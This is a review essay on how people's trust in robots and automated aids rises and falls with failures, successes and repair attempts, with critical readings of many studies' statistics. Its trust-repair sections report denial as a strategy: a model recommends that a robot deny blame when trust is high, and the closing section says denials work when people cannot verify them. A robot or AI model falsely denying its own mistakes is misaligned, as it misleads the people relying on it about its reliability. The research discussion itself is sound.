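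People may be rational to lose more trust after a failure than they gain after a success, even though this is called a "negativity bias". Suppose someone judges an aid by counting how often it has been right, and it has been right 8 times out of 10. Another success raises their estimate of its reliability from 80% to 82% (9 out of 11), while a failure lowers it to 73% (8 out of 11). The failure has four times the effect because they already expected a success. If the aid had been right 80 times out of 100, a success would raise the estimate by only 0.2 percentage points and a failure would lower it by 0.8. Counting therefore produces all three regularities without any bias. For an aid that has been right 75% of the time, a failure changes the estimate three times as much as a success, which is close to the ratio Yang and colleagues measured.

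Two of their results don't fit this explanation. The amount of trust people lost depended on whether the bad advice changed their final answer, which wouldn't matter to someone who was only counting. Counting should also produce a ratio of 9 to 1 for an aid that is right 90% of the time and a little over 2 to 1 for one that is right 70% of the time, but the researchers found no significant effect of reliability on the size of the steps. People are probably doing something more than counting. A good test would be to use a machine that people expect to fail. Someone who was counting would react more strongly to its successes, while someone with a real bias would still react more strongly to its failures.

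If trust does settle with experience, it matters how much evidence people have when they make up their minds. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes* (Furuya, Battistel and colleagues, 2024), 20 people in virtual reality watched a robot arm sort objects into two bins. They pressed a button when they felt they understood how reliable the arm was, and again when they noticed a change. They tended to decide before they had seen enough to be confident. Small samples can mislead, because an arm that sorts correctly only half the time will get at least three of its first four objects right in 31% of cases.

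### How large is the asymmetry for robots?

According to Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, a robot's failure lowers trust about 1.5 times as much as a success raises it. Kalluri attributes the figure to a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, *Evolving Trust in Robots*.

There are good reasons to doubt the figure of 1.5. The stated aim of the meta-analysis is to review the factors that influence trust, and the results Kalluri reproduces from it are all correlations, such as 0.60 between a robot's performance and people's trust. Correlations can't show whether failures change trust more than successes do. Kalluri also gives the number of studies in the meta-analysis as 69 in one place and 142 in another. The figure isn't usable until someone can identify the measurements behind it.

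Kalluri's simulation doesn't provide those measurements, because the 1.5 was one of its inputs. Over whole runs, the total trust lost was only 0.07 to 0.55 times the total gained, mostly because failures were rare, so this is little evidence against the asymmetry. A robot that is 90% reliable succeeds nine times for each failure, so even if each failure counts 1.5 times as much as a success, total losses are about a sixth of total gains.

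Naderi and colleagues measured how individual successes and failures changed people's trust in a real robot. Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks for a wall and, in a separate task, reported how many bricks were left in storage. On a 14-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, average trust rose by 11.2 points when the robot first succeeded at fetching bricks and fell by 19.5 when it failed. In the counting task, it rose by 9.0 and fell by 20.1. The drop after a failure was therefore about 1.7 times as large as the gain after a success in the fetching task, and about 2.2 times as large in the counting task.

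These figures are rough. The robot showed a happy face when it succeeded, which may have added to the gains, so the ratio for performance alone could be higher. The changes in trust are also several times larger than those in the picture experiment, probably because people rated the robot after one or two events instead of forty, and because the questionnaire includes an item on whether the robot meets the needs of the task. People who had just watched the robot fail to deliver might be expected to score it low on that item, and the average fell from 86 to 41.

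### Which failures do the most damage?

In the preregistered study *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 326 people watched online videos of a robot arm whose job was to put a plastic water bottle in the bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 of their payment on either the robot or a coin toss, and said how confident they were. The researchers combined the two answers into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot). The score measures perceived reliability rather than trust, and participants had little at stake beyond the bet because they were only watching.

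The table shows how the score changed after the first video. Some people saw only a failure, while others saw the robot fail and then succeed in the same video.

| What the robot did | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze for 15 seconds and gave up | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
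| Put a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |

A success with no failure before it raised the score by 1.31.

Failing to grip the bottle reduced trust the most, and smoothly putting the wrong object in the bin reduced it the least. One participant wrote that the robot was evidently able to move things but might not pick the right one. However, 42% of those who saw the flask go into the bin thought the robot had succeeded, so that result is weak evidence of how people judge a mistake they have noticed. The evidence that the five failures differ at all is also weak, because the *p*-value rose from 0.034 to 0.068 once the researchers corrected for having run three tests.

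Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, got a different ranking when people worked with a robot in person. Their 54 participants took turns with the robot placing pieces in six puzzles. The robot failed in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles by freezing for 15 seconds, putting a piece in the wrong place or failing to pick one up. People who saw all three failures rated freezing the least severe and the other two about equally severe.

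The two studies probably disagree about freezing because the robot did different things afterward. In the video, it froze, gave up and left the bottle on the table. In the puzzle, it froze while holding a piece and then put the piece where it belonged. One participant called the pause "processing time". When the robot in the video froze and then succeeded, its score rose about as much as if it had never frozen. So the two studies are consistent if people don't mind a pause as long as the robot finishes the job.

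Putting something in the wrong place was also a bigger problem in the puzzle than in the video bets, because people had to work with the result and correct it. One participant said the mistake made them think they had misread the puzzle themselves.

### Repeated and frightening failures

Tabatabaei and colleagues also tested whether it is worse for a robot to fail in the same way three times or in three different ways. The paper's abstract reports smaller reductions in trust and perceived intelligence when the robot repeated the same failure, but the difference in trust was not statistically significant. After the second failure, people rated the robot as less intelligent if the failure was new than if it was a repeat, but this difference had disappeared by the third failure. Only 18 people saw the same failure repeated, six for each type, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest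 effect on trust.

Average trust was 6.66 out of 7 after the first puzzle, which had no failure, and 5.69 after the first failure. It changed little in later ratings. Trust may have stabilised, and the paper cites work by Nesset and colleagues in which the first failure also reduced trust the most. But participants didn't rate their trust after the third and fifth puzzles, which the robot completed without failing, so trust might have recovered each time and then fallen again. In the brick experiment, the second failure reduced trust slightly more than the first, although it was in a different task.

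A failure also reduced people's trust more when the previous failure had been mild than when it had been severe. The researchers attribute this to people still expecting the robot to be fairly reliable after a mild failure. This would also help explain why later failures do less harm, since people have already lowered their expectations.

None of these failures could have hurt anyone. *Interaction Needs and Opportunities for Failing Robots* describes a 2019 experiment by Morales, Carter and colleagues in which a large industrial robot packed groceries for 64 people. The robot threw a foam potato past some participants' shoulders and waved a cereal box close to others. It also damaged property, either by crushing a bag of crisps or pushing the shopping off the table. At another point it failed to pick up a cereal box, and the researchers recorded whether the person helped.

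About 81% of people helped when the opportunity came before the frightening and destructive failures, and about 60% when it came after them. With 32 people in each order, chance could just about produce a gap this large. Helping is also an indirect measure of trust, because it meant reaching into the robot's workspace, and someone might think a robot is good at packing groceries and still prefer to keep their hands away from it.

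### Do early failures hurt most?

The two slalom experiments seem to disagree about when a robot's failures harm trust most. As Morales and colleagues summarise them, the first found that late errors most harmed the ratings people gave after a run, while the second found that early drops in reliability most harmed trust overall.

Both can be true because the measures are different. The second experiment used the area under the curve of trust ratings during the run. If trust falls early and recovers slowly, it stays low for most of the run, which makes the area much smaller. If trust falls near the end, the area shrinks only a little, but the failure is still fresh in people's minds when they fill in the questionnaire.

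An early failure would lower average trust more than a late one even if people judged the robot only by its success rate so far. If a robot fails once in ten attempts, their estimate of its reliability will end at 90% whenever the failure happens. But their average estimate over the ten attempts will be 81% if the robot fails on the second attempt and 98% if it fails on the ninth. A lower average after an early failure therefore doesn't show that people judge early failures more harshly. But if late failures lower the final rating more, counting successes can't explain it, and people must be giving more weight to recent events.

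Other experiments that Morales and colleagues describe also conflict. Rossi and colleagues gave people illustrated stories about a robot and asked whether they would trust it in a later emergency. Severe errors reduced trust more when they came early in the story. Lucas and colleagues studied a robot that talked with people while they ranked items, and found that late errors reduced its influence over them more than early ones did. The robot could recover from early errors, especially if it made social conversation afterwards.

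In both of these experiments the outcome came after the errors, so the difference between area and final rating can't explain the conflict, but the tasks might. The talking robot's errors were mistakes in conversation, and it had time to regain people's trust after an early one. A severe error at the start of a story may affect how people read the rest of it, particularly if the story ends in an emergency. Varying timing and risk together with the same robot would help test this explanation, but nobody seems to have done it.

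Kaniarasu and colleagues found that drivers took longer to respond to warnings when the robot's reliability dropped near the start. A robot that relied on people intervening to detect a loss of trust would therefore be slowest to detect it early on, when it has the least information about them.

### Does a success soon afterwards undo the damage?

In the video study, one success was enough to restore trust after a failure. Violette and colleagues found no difference in trust between people who saw the robot fail and then succeed in the same video and people who only saw it succeed. In the picture experiment, one success made up for only about a third of a failure. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), a study of automated driving, also found that trust fell drastically when people first saw the car make errors, then returned gradually over several intersections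 if it made no more.

The difference most likely comes from what people count as one attempt. A robot that drops a bottle, tries again and gets it in the bin has done what the participants were betting on, so they may see the whole video as a success that took a little longer. In the picture experiment, the aid couldn't correct a wrong recommendation because the next trial was about a different picture.

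People who saw only a failure in the first video still scored 0.70 points lower than the comparison group after two further videos in which the robot succeeded. This is not clear evidence of lasting damage, because the comparison group had by then seen three successes rather than two, and the extra success could account for some or all of the gap. The gap was also small, and 95% of all participants were by then betting on the robot with at least moderate confidence.

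Mason and colleagues found a similar pattern in their maze. Trust dipped when the robot gave poor directions and recovered when it gave good ones again, though the dip was not statistically significant with only 12 people. Several participants gave the robot 10 out of 10 after the first good run, and nobody did after the last one, although its directions were just as good.

Success may do less to restore trust when the failure was frightening. People who had seen the grocery robot throw or wave things were still less willing to help, even though it packed several items correctly between its failures. Packing a tin correctly doesn't show that the robot's arm is safe to reach past.

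## How does trust change over weeks, and how much do people differ?

Most of the experiments so far lasted about an hour or less. Someone who shares a home or a workplace with a robot will see it hundreds of times, but few researchers have followed people for even a few weeks.

### Three weeks in a house

In *Evaluating people's perceptions of trust in a robot*, Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues had six people visit a house in Britain twice a week for three weeks. A large humanoid robot, Care-O-bot 4, served them drinks, played games with them and booked a restaurant. It also made two serious errors with each participant: it told a visitor something private about them, and it appeared to have left the gas on. Three people saw both errors on the first day, and the other three saw them on the last. The robot made no mistakes on the other days.

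The last visit ended with a simulated fire in the garage. The robot asked people whether to deal with the fire itself, work on it together, leave it to them, or call the fire brigade. Of the three who had seen the errors that day, two left the fire to the robot and one chose to work with it. None of the three who had seen the errors on the first day wanted the robot involved.

The researchers concluded that early errors do more harm, as they had in their earlier experiment with illustrated stories. Six people are too few to show this. If three of the six would have involved the robot whenever its errors came, chance alone would put all three in the same group one time in ten. That is the most lopsided split possible with two groups of three, so the experiment could not have given strong evidence about timing.

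People who chose the fire brigade rated the robot as more reliable (6.17 out of 7 on average) than people who trusted it with the fire (4.17). Calling the fire brigade is sensible whatever you think of the robot, so the choice may be a poor measure of trust. Rossi and colleagues also gave their questionnaires only at the start and end of the three weeks, so the study can't show how trust changed from visit to visit.

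It does suggest that people can spend weeks with a robot and still trust it only with certain things. All six said they would let it remind them to take medicine, but they would not trust it to look after people they loved or walk their pet.

### Longer and larger studies

*A Three-Layered Framework for Estimating Human Trust in Robots During Repeated Interactions* (Alzahrani, Robinson and Ahmad) describes research on repeated interaction as limited. Much of it consists of surveys, simulations or very small samples. In one set of online surveys about automated cars and medical systems, people's trust stayed much the same from round to round, but answering the surveys gave them no new experience of the machines. When Miller and colleagues had a robot approach people in a laboratory, people's trust beforehand was not significantly associated with their trust afterwards.

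The clearest evidence of how trust changes over weeks comes from cars. Beggiato and colleagues (2015) measured drivers' trust in adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, over ten drives in two months. Trust rose, then levelled off after about the fifth drive. This resembles the stabilisation that Yang and colleagues found within a single session. Trust may also last through a break, since Hartwich and colleagues (2019) found no significant difference between people's trust after a simulated automated drive and their trust eight weeks later, just before a real one.

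Driverless taxis should be a good place to study this, because many people now ride in them repeatedly, but the recent studies don't yet follow passengers from ride to ride. *Users' Trust Evolvement in Fully Driverless Robotaxis During First Ride* (2026) covers one ride per person. In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied 33 people who encountered the cars as pedestrians. *Trust in the wild*, by Guirado, Oum and colleagues, has the largest sample, with 811 residents of the San Francisco Bay Area, including 376 robotaxi passengers, but it surveyed them at only one point in time.

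Surveying passengers only once can mislead, because those with low trust may have already stopped riding. Suppose half of first-time riders rate their trust at 6 and half at 2, for an average of 4. If the second half never ride again, a survey of regular passengers will show an average of 6, although nobody's trust has changed. To measure the effect of experience, researchers would have to question the same people after their first, fifth and twentieth rides, and keep questioning those who stopped riding.

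### Trusting a robot's competence and trusting that it cares

Time may also affect some kinds of trust more than others. Cognitive trust is the belief that a robot is competent and reliable. Affective trust is the belief that it cares about you and is emotionally close to you. A common view in research on human relationships is that cognitive trust comes first, because people can judge competence quickly, and that affective trust grows as they get to know each other.

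*What's on your mind?* (Ning, Centeio Jorge and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 40 people and a small social robot called Navel. Each person told Navel about a personal concern, drew a card covered in symbols, and discussed with the robot what the card might mean for them. They did this three times, for four or five minutes each, and rated both kinds of trust after each conversation. With half of them, Navel was warm, used their name and remembered earlier topics. With the other half, it kept a neutral face and spoke formally.

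Average affective trust rose from 4.51 after the first conversation to 4.86 after the third. Cognitive trust did not change significantly, and one participant said Navel had seemed professional from the start. People who met the warm version reported more affective trust than the others (5.07 against 4.36). Their cognitive trust was also a little higher, but that difference could be due to chance.

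The researchers conclude that cognitive trust develops early and affective trust gradually. The results fit this but are weak evidence for it. One measure changed significantly and the other didn't, but showing that they changed at different rates would take a direct comparison. Navel also performed about equally well each time, so people had little reason to revise their view of its competence. If it had started giving foolish advice in the second conversation, cognitive trust would probably have changed much faster than affective trust.

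Everyone also saw the cards in the same order, so part of the increase could be due to the third card. The session took about 45 minutes, which some participants said was too short to form an emotional bond. We therefore can't learn much from the study about a robot that someone has lived with for a year.

### The same mistake by a person and by a robot

*Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* (Guo, 2026), a master's thesis, tracked how different kinds of trust changed when a teammate made a mistake. Forty people built figures out of blocks from a teammate's spoken instructions. Twenty worked with the robot Navel, and the other 20 worked with a person following the same script. The first round went well. In the second, the teammate left out a block and then admitted the mistake. Before the third, the teammate apologised, explained the mistake and promised to be more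 careful, and then gave correct instructions.

After each round, people rated the teammate's benevolence (whether it cared about them), its competence, and their own willingness to rely on it. The overall score is the average of the three.

| Measure | Teammate | Baseline | After the mistake | After recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Human | 5.94 | 4.63 | 5.75 |
| Overall | Robot | 4.75 | 4.42 | 5.24 |
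| Benevolence | Human | 5.39 | 5.22 | 5.58 |
| Benevolence | Robot | 3.36 | 4.54 | 4.99 |
| Competence | Human | 6.32 | 4.31 | 5.96 |
| Competence | Robot | 6.19 | 4.39 | 5.81 |
| Willingness to rely | Human | 6.10 | 4.35 | 5.70 |
| Willingness to rely | Robot | 4.71 | 4.34 | 4.92 |

The mistake lowered the human teammate's overall score by 1.31 points and the robot's by only 0.33. Guo had predicted the opposite, because people are thought to expect near-perfection from machines and so to judge their errors more harshly.

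After the robot's mistake, people's opinion of its competence fell by 1.80 points, almost as much as for the human (2.01). The robot's overall score changed little because its benevolence score, which is part of the average, rose by 1.18 at the same time. People may have warmed to a robot that took the blame, or they may have been getting used to it.

Willingness to rely also fell much less for the robot, by 0.37 points compared with 1.75 for the other teammate. But it started much lower for the robot, and after the mistake it was practically the same for both. Guo suggests that people had less trust in the robot to lose. That seems right for willingness to rely, but the explanation isn't needed for competence, where the two teammates started level and fell by similar amounts.

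The average is just as misleading about recovery. Overall trust in the robot finished 0.49 points above its baseline, but all of that gain came from benevolence and, to a small extent, willingness to rely. The robot's competence score was still 0.38 below where it began, although with 20 people a gap of that size could be chance. A designer who looked only at the overall score might conclude that the robot's mistake had done no harm, or even that failing and apologising had made people trust it more.

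By contrast, Alzahrani and colleagues report that an experiment by Alarcon and others with a small humanoid robot found people less forgiving of performance errors by the robot than by a person. Such results would be easier to compare if researchers always reported competence separately, since a robot's overall trust score may start low for reasons unrelated to its performance.

### Bayesian decision makers, disbelievers and oscillators

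These results are also averages over people. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, studied how much individuals differ from the average. Their 130 participants searched drone photographs for threats while using a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target. At the start of each of 100 trials, an automated detector announced "Danger" or "Clear", which participants could accept with or without checking the photographs themselves. The detector was right between 62% and 70% of the time, depending on the group. After each trial, participants learned whether the detector had been right and rated their trust in it.

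The researchers then reduced each person's 100 ratings to two numbers, the person's average trust, calculated on a logarithmic scale, and how badly a mathematical model predicted the ratings. The model estimates trust from the detector's successes and failures, using separate weights for each person. Its predictions change smoothly and stabilize with experience.

Chung and Yang sorted people on these two numbers using k-means clustering. The researcher chooses how many groups to make, and the program gives each group a starting centre. It assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. They chose three groups because a fourth would have brought people only slightly closer to their group's centre.

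| Group | People | Typical trust (0 to 1) | Typical prediction error | Followed the detector blindly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 0.57 | 0.057 | 42% of trials |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 0.12 | 0.064 | 18% of trials |
| Oscillators | 14 | 0.38 | 0.243 | 40% of trials |

(The typical trust figures convert the logarithmic averages back to the original scale.)

Bayesian decision makers have fairly high trust, and the model predicts their ratings well. They are named after Bayesian statistics, which uses new evidence to adjust an existing estimate. Disbelievers have very low trust throughout, and oscillators' trust swings up and down.

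### Are the groups real?

K-means will divide any set of people into three groups if a researcher asks for three, even if they vary smoothly. For example, it would sort people by height into short, medium and tall. So finding three groups is not evidence that there are three types of people.

Some better evidence supports the three groups. Two earlier experiments with more reliable machines produced the same ones. Disbelievers also checked the photographs themselves more often, in 78% of trials compared with 51% for Bayesian decision makers. They lost points on the joystick task by doing this, and their detection score didn't improve significantly. The clustering used only trust ratings, so the difference in checking wasn't built into the groups.

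But the earlier experiments used much the same method, so they would tend to produce the same groups. Teams that clustered people on other measures found two groups instead of three. One team called its groups followers and preservers, and another called theirs confident and skeptical. The number of groups seems to depend partly on what researchers measure.

The distinction between disbelievers and Bayesian decision makers is especially doubtful. The model predicted both groups about equally well, so disbelievers' trust also followed the detector's record regularly, but at a much lower level. Their fitted weights look different, with a failure counting about 15 times as much as a success on average, but this may only reflect their low ratings, because the model needs weights like these to keep trust low. If a detector is right two-thirds of the time, those weights make predicted trust settle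 at about 0.12, which is where disbelievers' ratings were.

The logarithm also helps separate disbelievers from the rest. It makes the gap between 0.1 and 0.2 as large as the gap between 0.4 and 0.8, which spreads out people with low trust and squeezes everyone else together.

Oscillators are harder to judge. *Associations between Trust Dynamics and Personal Characteristics*, a shorter paper by Chung and Yang on the same experiment, reports that the model has great difficulty predicting oscillators' trust. This is close to being true by definition, since people were put in that group because the model's prediction error for them was large. Some of them may really change their minds after every trial. Others may have rated only how the detector had just done, which would make their answers jump between high and low even if their overall opinion was steady. Oscillators followed the detector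 blindly about as often as Bayesian decision makers did, which fits the second explanation slightly better.

So far, the oscillator group describes how 14 people filled in a scale during one session. The best test of whether it also describes a kind of person would be to give the same people a different machine a month later and see whether most of them were still oscillators.

For now, it seems safest to treat the three groups as convenient labels for parts of a continuous range. People do differ widely, though. When a detector was right about two-thirds of the time, some people rated their trust in it near 0.6 and others about 0.1.

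### Predicting who will be in which group

If a questionnaire could predict how someone's trust was likely to change, a robot could adjust before they started working together. Chung and Yang measured 28 personal characteristics before the experiment, and seven of them differed significantly between the groups. Disbelievers expected less from automation and scored higher on neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious or upset. Oscillators were more extraverted and cheerful, scored higher on intellect (being imaginative and having wide interests), and believed more strongly in separate roles for men and women.

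With 28 comparisons, one or two would probably be significant by chance. Seven were significant, so some of the differences are likely to be real, but it's hard to say which. The lowest *p*-value was 0.008, and a strict correction for 28 tests would require one below 0.002. The most believable finding is that disbelievers expected less of automation, because most people would predict it. The profile of oscillators is based on 14 people.

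The researchers then used the seven characteristics to build a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. It put people in the right group 70% of the time. Ignoring the questionnaire and predicting "Bayesian decision maker" for everyone would be just as accurate, because 91 of the 130 people (70%) were in that group.

Such a program would never identify a disbeliever or an oscillator, but the tree reportedly identified 88% of the disbelievers and all of the oscillators. If those figures held for new people, the tree would be useful despite its overall accuracy.

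The tree's accuracy figures may not hold for new people. Chung and Yang describe setting aside a fifth of the participants, 26 people, to test the tree, but no whole number out of 26 gives 70.0%, while 91 out of 130 does. Likewise, 88% is exactly 22 of the 25 disbelievers in the full sample. The figures therefore seem to include the people whose data built the tree, and a tree can do well on those people partly by memorising their data. If so, it also misclassified 36 of the 91 Bayesian decision makers, so about half of the people it flagged as unusual were not.

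A robot would probably learn more from watching someone for a few minutes than from asking whether they are extraverted. Disbelievers' trust was low throughout, so a robot might well be able to identify them from their first few ratings.

### Culture

Earlier studies that Chung and Yang review linked trust in automation to cultural values. People who valued individualism, or a form of collectivism based on equality, tended to trust automation more than people who valued authority and self-sacrifice for the group. Most of these studies measured trust only once, so they show differences in how much people trust automation but not in how that trust changes.

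In the 130-person experiment, the three groups differed in only one cultural value, belief in separate gender roles. They had similar scores for collectivism, acceptance of unequal power, discomfort with uncertainty and long-term thinking. But these comparisons were within one sample, whose average age was under 23. To find out whether people in one country lose more trust after a robot fails than people in another, researchers would have to run the same task in both.

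## Can a robot repair trust after a failure?

After a failure, a robot can carry on, and its next success may restore the person's trust. It can also apologise, explain what went wrong or correct the mistake. Researchers call any such attempt trust repair.

### Apologies, explanations, promises and denials

Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan test trust repair in a virtual warehouse. A robot brings the participant ten boxes, one at a time, and the participant checks each box's serial number against a number on a screen. *Having the Right Attitude* describes a 2022 experiment in which the robot brought the wrong box three times. Depending on the group, it then apologised ("I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time"), explained ("I see, that was the wrong serial number"), promised to do better next time, or denied the mistake and said that something else must have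 gone wrong. In a fifth group it stayed silent.

In *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*, Esterwood (2023) gives a different reason why each message might repair trust. An apology expresses regret and encourages people to forgive. An explanation informs them about the cause of the failure. A promise encourages them to forget by turning their attention to the future. A denial usually misinforms them by wrongly placing the blame elsewhere.

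People can also learn more about the robot's next attempt from some messages than from others. If a robot dropped a glass because its gripper was wet, and someone has since dried the gripper, people have good reason to expect better next time. An apology alone doesn't give them a reason to expect that, though it does show that the robot has registered the mistake.

In practice the categories overlap. Trust repair studies often use apologies with several parts, and *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six: regret, an explanation, an admission of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise and a request for forgiveness. One experiment's "apology" may therefore include another's "explanation", which makes their results hard to compare.

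Robots can also repair trust by correcting their own mistakes. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe an experiment by Lane and others in which robots that did this without asking restored more trust than robots that waited for permission or did nothing.

### Comparing repair with silence

Trust can recover without any repair, because people see the robot succeed again. Suppose trust falls from 70 to 50 after a failure, then rises to 62 after the robot apologises and handles the next object well. If trust also climbs back to 60 among people whose robot said nothing, the apology added only 2 of the 12 points. To measure the effect of a repair, researchers need a comparison group whose robot fails in the same way and stays silent.

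In the brick-fetching experiment by Naderi and colleagues, the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance after each failure. Average trust then rose from 57.0 to 65.6 out of 100 in the fetching task, recovering 44% of the trust lost, and from 54.1 to 61.8 in the counting task, recovering 38%. Every participant received the apology, so nobody can tell how much of this recovery it caused. Trust barely changed during a pause afterwards, which suggests that it doesn't simply rise with time, although any such rise might have finished by then.

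The questionnaire in that experiment also included items on whether the robot was friendly and communicated well, and an apology is a form of friendly communication. Scores for warmth and interaction recovered strongly, while scores for competence recovered only partly. After one failure, 90% of participants would have given the robot another chance at a similar task, compared with 63% after two failures and two apologies.

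Tabatabaei and colleagues did include a robot that carried on as if nothing had happened. People rated it lower than a robot that apologised because something "might have gone wrong", and lower than one that named its mistake and apologised. The difference was clearest when the robot had misplaced a puzzle piece or failed to grip one. The robot that named these mistakes also corrected them, which may explain part of its higher rating. The robot that apologised vaguely left any fixing to the participant, yet people still rated it above the one that carried on. They may have valued the apology, or just the sign that the robot could detect a problem.

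### A small average effect

By 2022, experiments on trust repair had produced contradictory results. In their review of earlier work, Esterwood and Robert counted three studies in which a robot's apologies repaired trust, three in which they made no difference, and one in which they lowered trust in the robot's performance. Explanations repaired trust in one study and failed to in three. In another, they made the robot seem less deceitful but no more capable.

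*Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports a meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert, which combined the results of 22 studies with 3,763 participants. Each study compared some form of repair with no repair. Overall, repair had a small but statistically significant effect on trust, which Esterwood called "not practically meaningful". Apologies and explanations were the most effective.

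An effect is commonly called small when the averages of two groups differ by about 0.2 standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how much individuals vary.) With a difference of that size, about 58% of the people whose robot attempted a repair would trust it more than the average person whose robot stayed silent, compared with 50% if repair had no effect.

Failures change trust far more than repairs do. In the 2022 warehouse experiment, after a robot's first error, with no repair, people's trust in it was 1.76 standard deviations lower than their trust in a robot that made no errors. A repair that raised trust by 0.2 standard deviations would recover about a ninth of that loss.

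An effect this small could also explain why the earlier studies disagreed. An experiment with 20 people per group would detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations only about one time in ten, and researchers would need nearly 400 people per group to detect it four times in five. Many of the studies that found no effect may therefore have been too small to detect one. Small studies that did find an effect tend to overestimate it, because only an unusually large difference would have reached statistical significance.

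Esterwood concludes that researchers need to change direction. That may undervalue apologies, since an apology takes a robot only a sentence and even a slight benefit could be worth having. Repairs could also help with some people and backfire with others, which an average would not show.

### Repeated failures

In Esterwood and Robert's *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), 240 people worked with a robot that made mistakes and responded with apologies, explanations, promises or denials. None of these responses fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness after three mistakes, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023). Esterwood adds that apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, while denials consistently did worst.

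The experiment measured trustworthiness only once, at the end, so it can't show that people give up on a robot at its third mistake, as the title suggests. A repair might have worked after the first mistake and stopped working later, or never worked at all. *When Robots Say No* (2025) raises the possibility that the mistakes came too close together for trust to recover in between.

It isn't clear that trust should have recovered fully, either. A robot that picks three wrong boxes out of ten is right 70% of the time. Anyone who first expected it to be nearly perfect was right to trust it less by the end, whatever the robot said.

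Promises are especially risky for a robot that may fail again. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite two experiments on promises. In one, by Karli and others, a promise raised trust more than an explanation did. In the other, by Nesset and others, the robot failed again after making a promise, and trust fell further than when it had said nothing about its failure. A robot that fails again after a promise has also broken its word, which gives people another reason to judge it badly.

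### Who responds to which repair?

The 2022 experiment tested whether people's attitudes towards robots alter the effect of a repair. Before the task, 100 participants, in five groups of 20, said how much they would enjoy working with a robot. They then rated their trust in the robot before and after each of its three errors.

On average, what the robot said made no significant difference to trust after any of the errors. People's attitudes toward working with robots mattered only after the second error, and mainly when the robot promised to do better. The more positive their attitudes, the less trust they lost after that promise. People with the least positive attitudes may have lost more trust after a promise than after anything else the robot said.

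Esterwood and Robert explain this with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when new information contradicts what they believe. Someone who likes robots and has just watched one fail can resolve the discomfort by believing its promise. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure dissonance, and the theory doesn't explain why the effect appeared at the second error and vanished at the third. The evidence for the effect is also weak, because the *p*-value for the second error was 0.03, and a strict correction for testing three errors separately would require one below 0.017.

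In a larger experiment, *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) asked 400 people how far they thought a robot could feel emotions and form intentions, before it made the same three errors. They reasoned that an apology should seem insincere from a machine that can't feel regret, and that a promise should mean little if the machine can't intend anything. They found that these beliefs mattered for how well apologies and denials worked.

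Differences between people may explain some of the contradictions among earlier studies. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) criticises researchers for looking mostly at outside factors, such as the timing of a repair or the severity of the failure, and neglecting how a person's experience, ability and motivation affect how they process the message. Naderi and colleagues saw a hint of this in the five participants with the least favourable views of robots, whose trust fell further after the first apology. Several of them said that on a noisy building site they would rather the robot took immediate action. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, but their preference for action is reasonable.

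### A robot that explains or denies

If the best repair depends on the person, it may also depend on how much that person trusts the robot at the moment. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, tested this in an online simulation of a hospital. In each of 60 rounds, participants either sent a robot to deliver medicine by itself or drove it there by remote control, and then did a counting task. The robot succeeded in 75% of its solo deliveries. When it failed, it gave one of four kinds of message:

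- a short explanation, for example that it had mixed up the room numbers
- a long explanation, for example that a smudge on its cameras had confused it and a member of staff had cleaned the lens
- an apology with a promise that the mistake wouldn't happen again
- a denial, for example that the room information it had received was wrong

The researchers fitted a hidden Markov model to the choices of 16 people. The model treats trust as either high or low, and infers which it is from what people do. It gave these probabilities:

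| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Failure, short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Failure, long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Failure, apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Failure, denial | 0.88 | 0 |

According to the model, a robot that has just failed should give a long explanation if the person's trust is low, and deny responsibility if it is high. A long explanation is the message most likely to raise low trust, but a short one is better at maintaining high trust. No message raised low trust as often as a successful delivery did.

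These estimates come from a small amount of data. The 16 people made 960 choices in total. If they had sent the robot every time, it would have failed about 240 times, or 60 times for each kind of message, but they often drove it themselves, so there were fewer failures than that. If 30 of those 60 failures happened when trust was low, the gap between 0.10 and 0.04 would be a difference of about two occasions. The experiment also had no condition in which the robot said nothing, so we can compare the messages with each other but not with silence. Mangalindan and colleagues planned to build a policy from the model and test it on people, but had not yet done so.

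The long explanation may have worked because of its content rather than its length. It was the only message that told people someone had fixed the fault or was fixing it, which the researchers suggest reassured them.

### Trust that the robot doesn't deserve

Denials did worst in the warehouse and best at protecting high trust in the hospital, probably because a denial works best when people can't tell whether it is true. In the warehouse, people had just compared the serial numbers themselves, so they knew the robot had brought the wrong box when it insisted that it hadn't. In the hospital, people had no way to check whether the robot had received the wrong room number.

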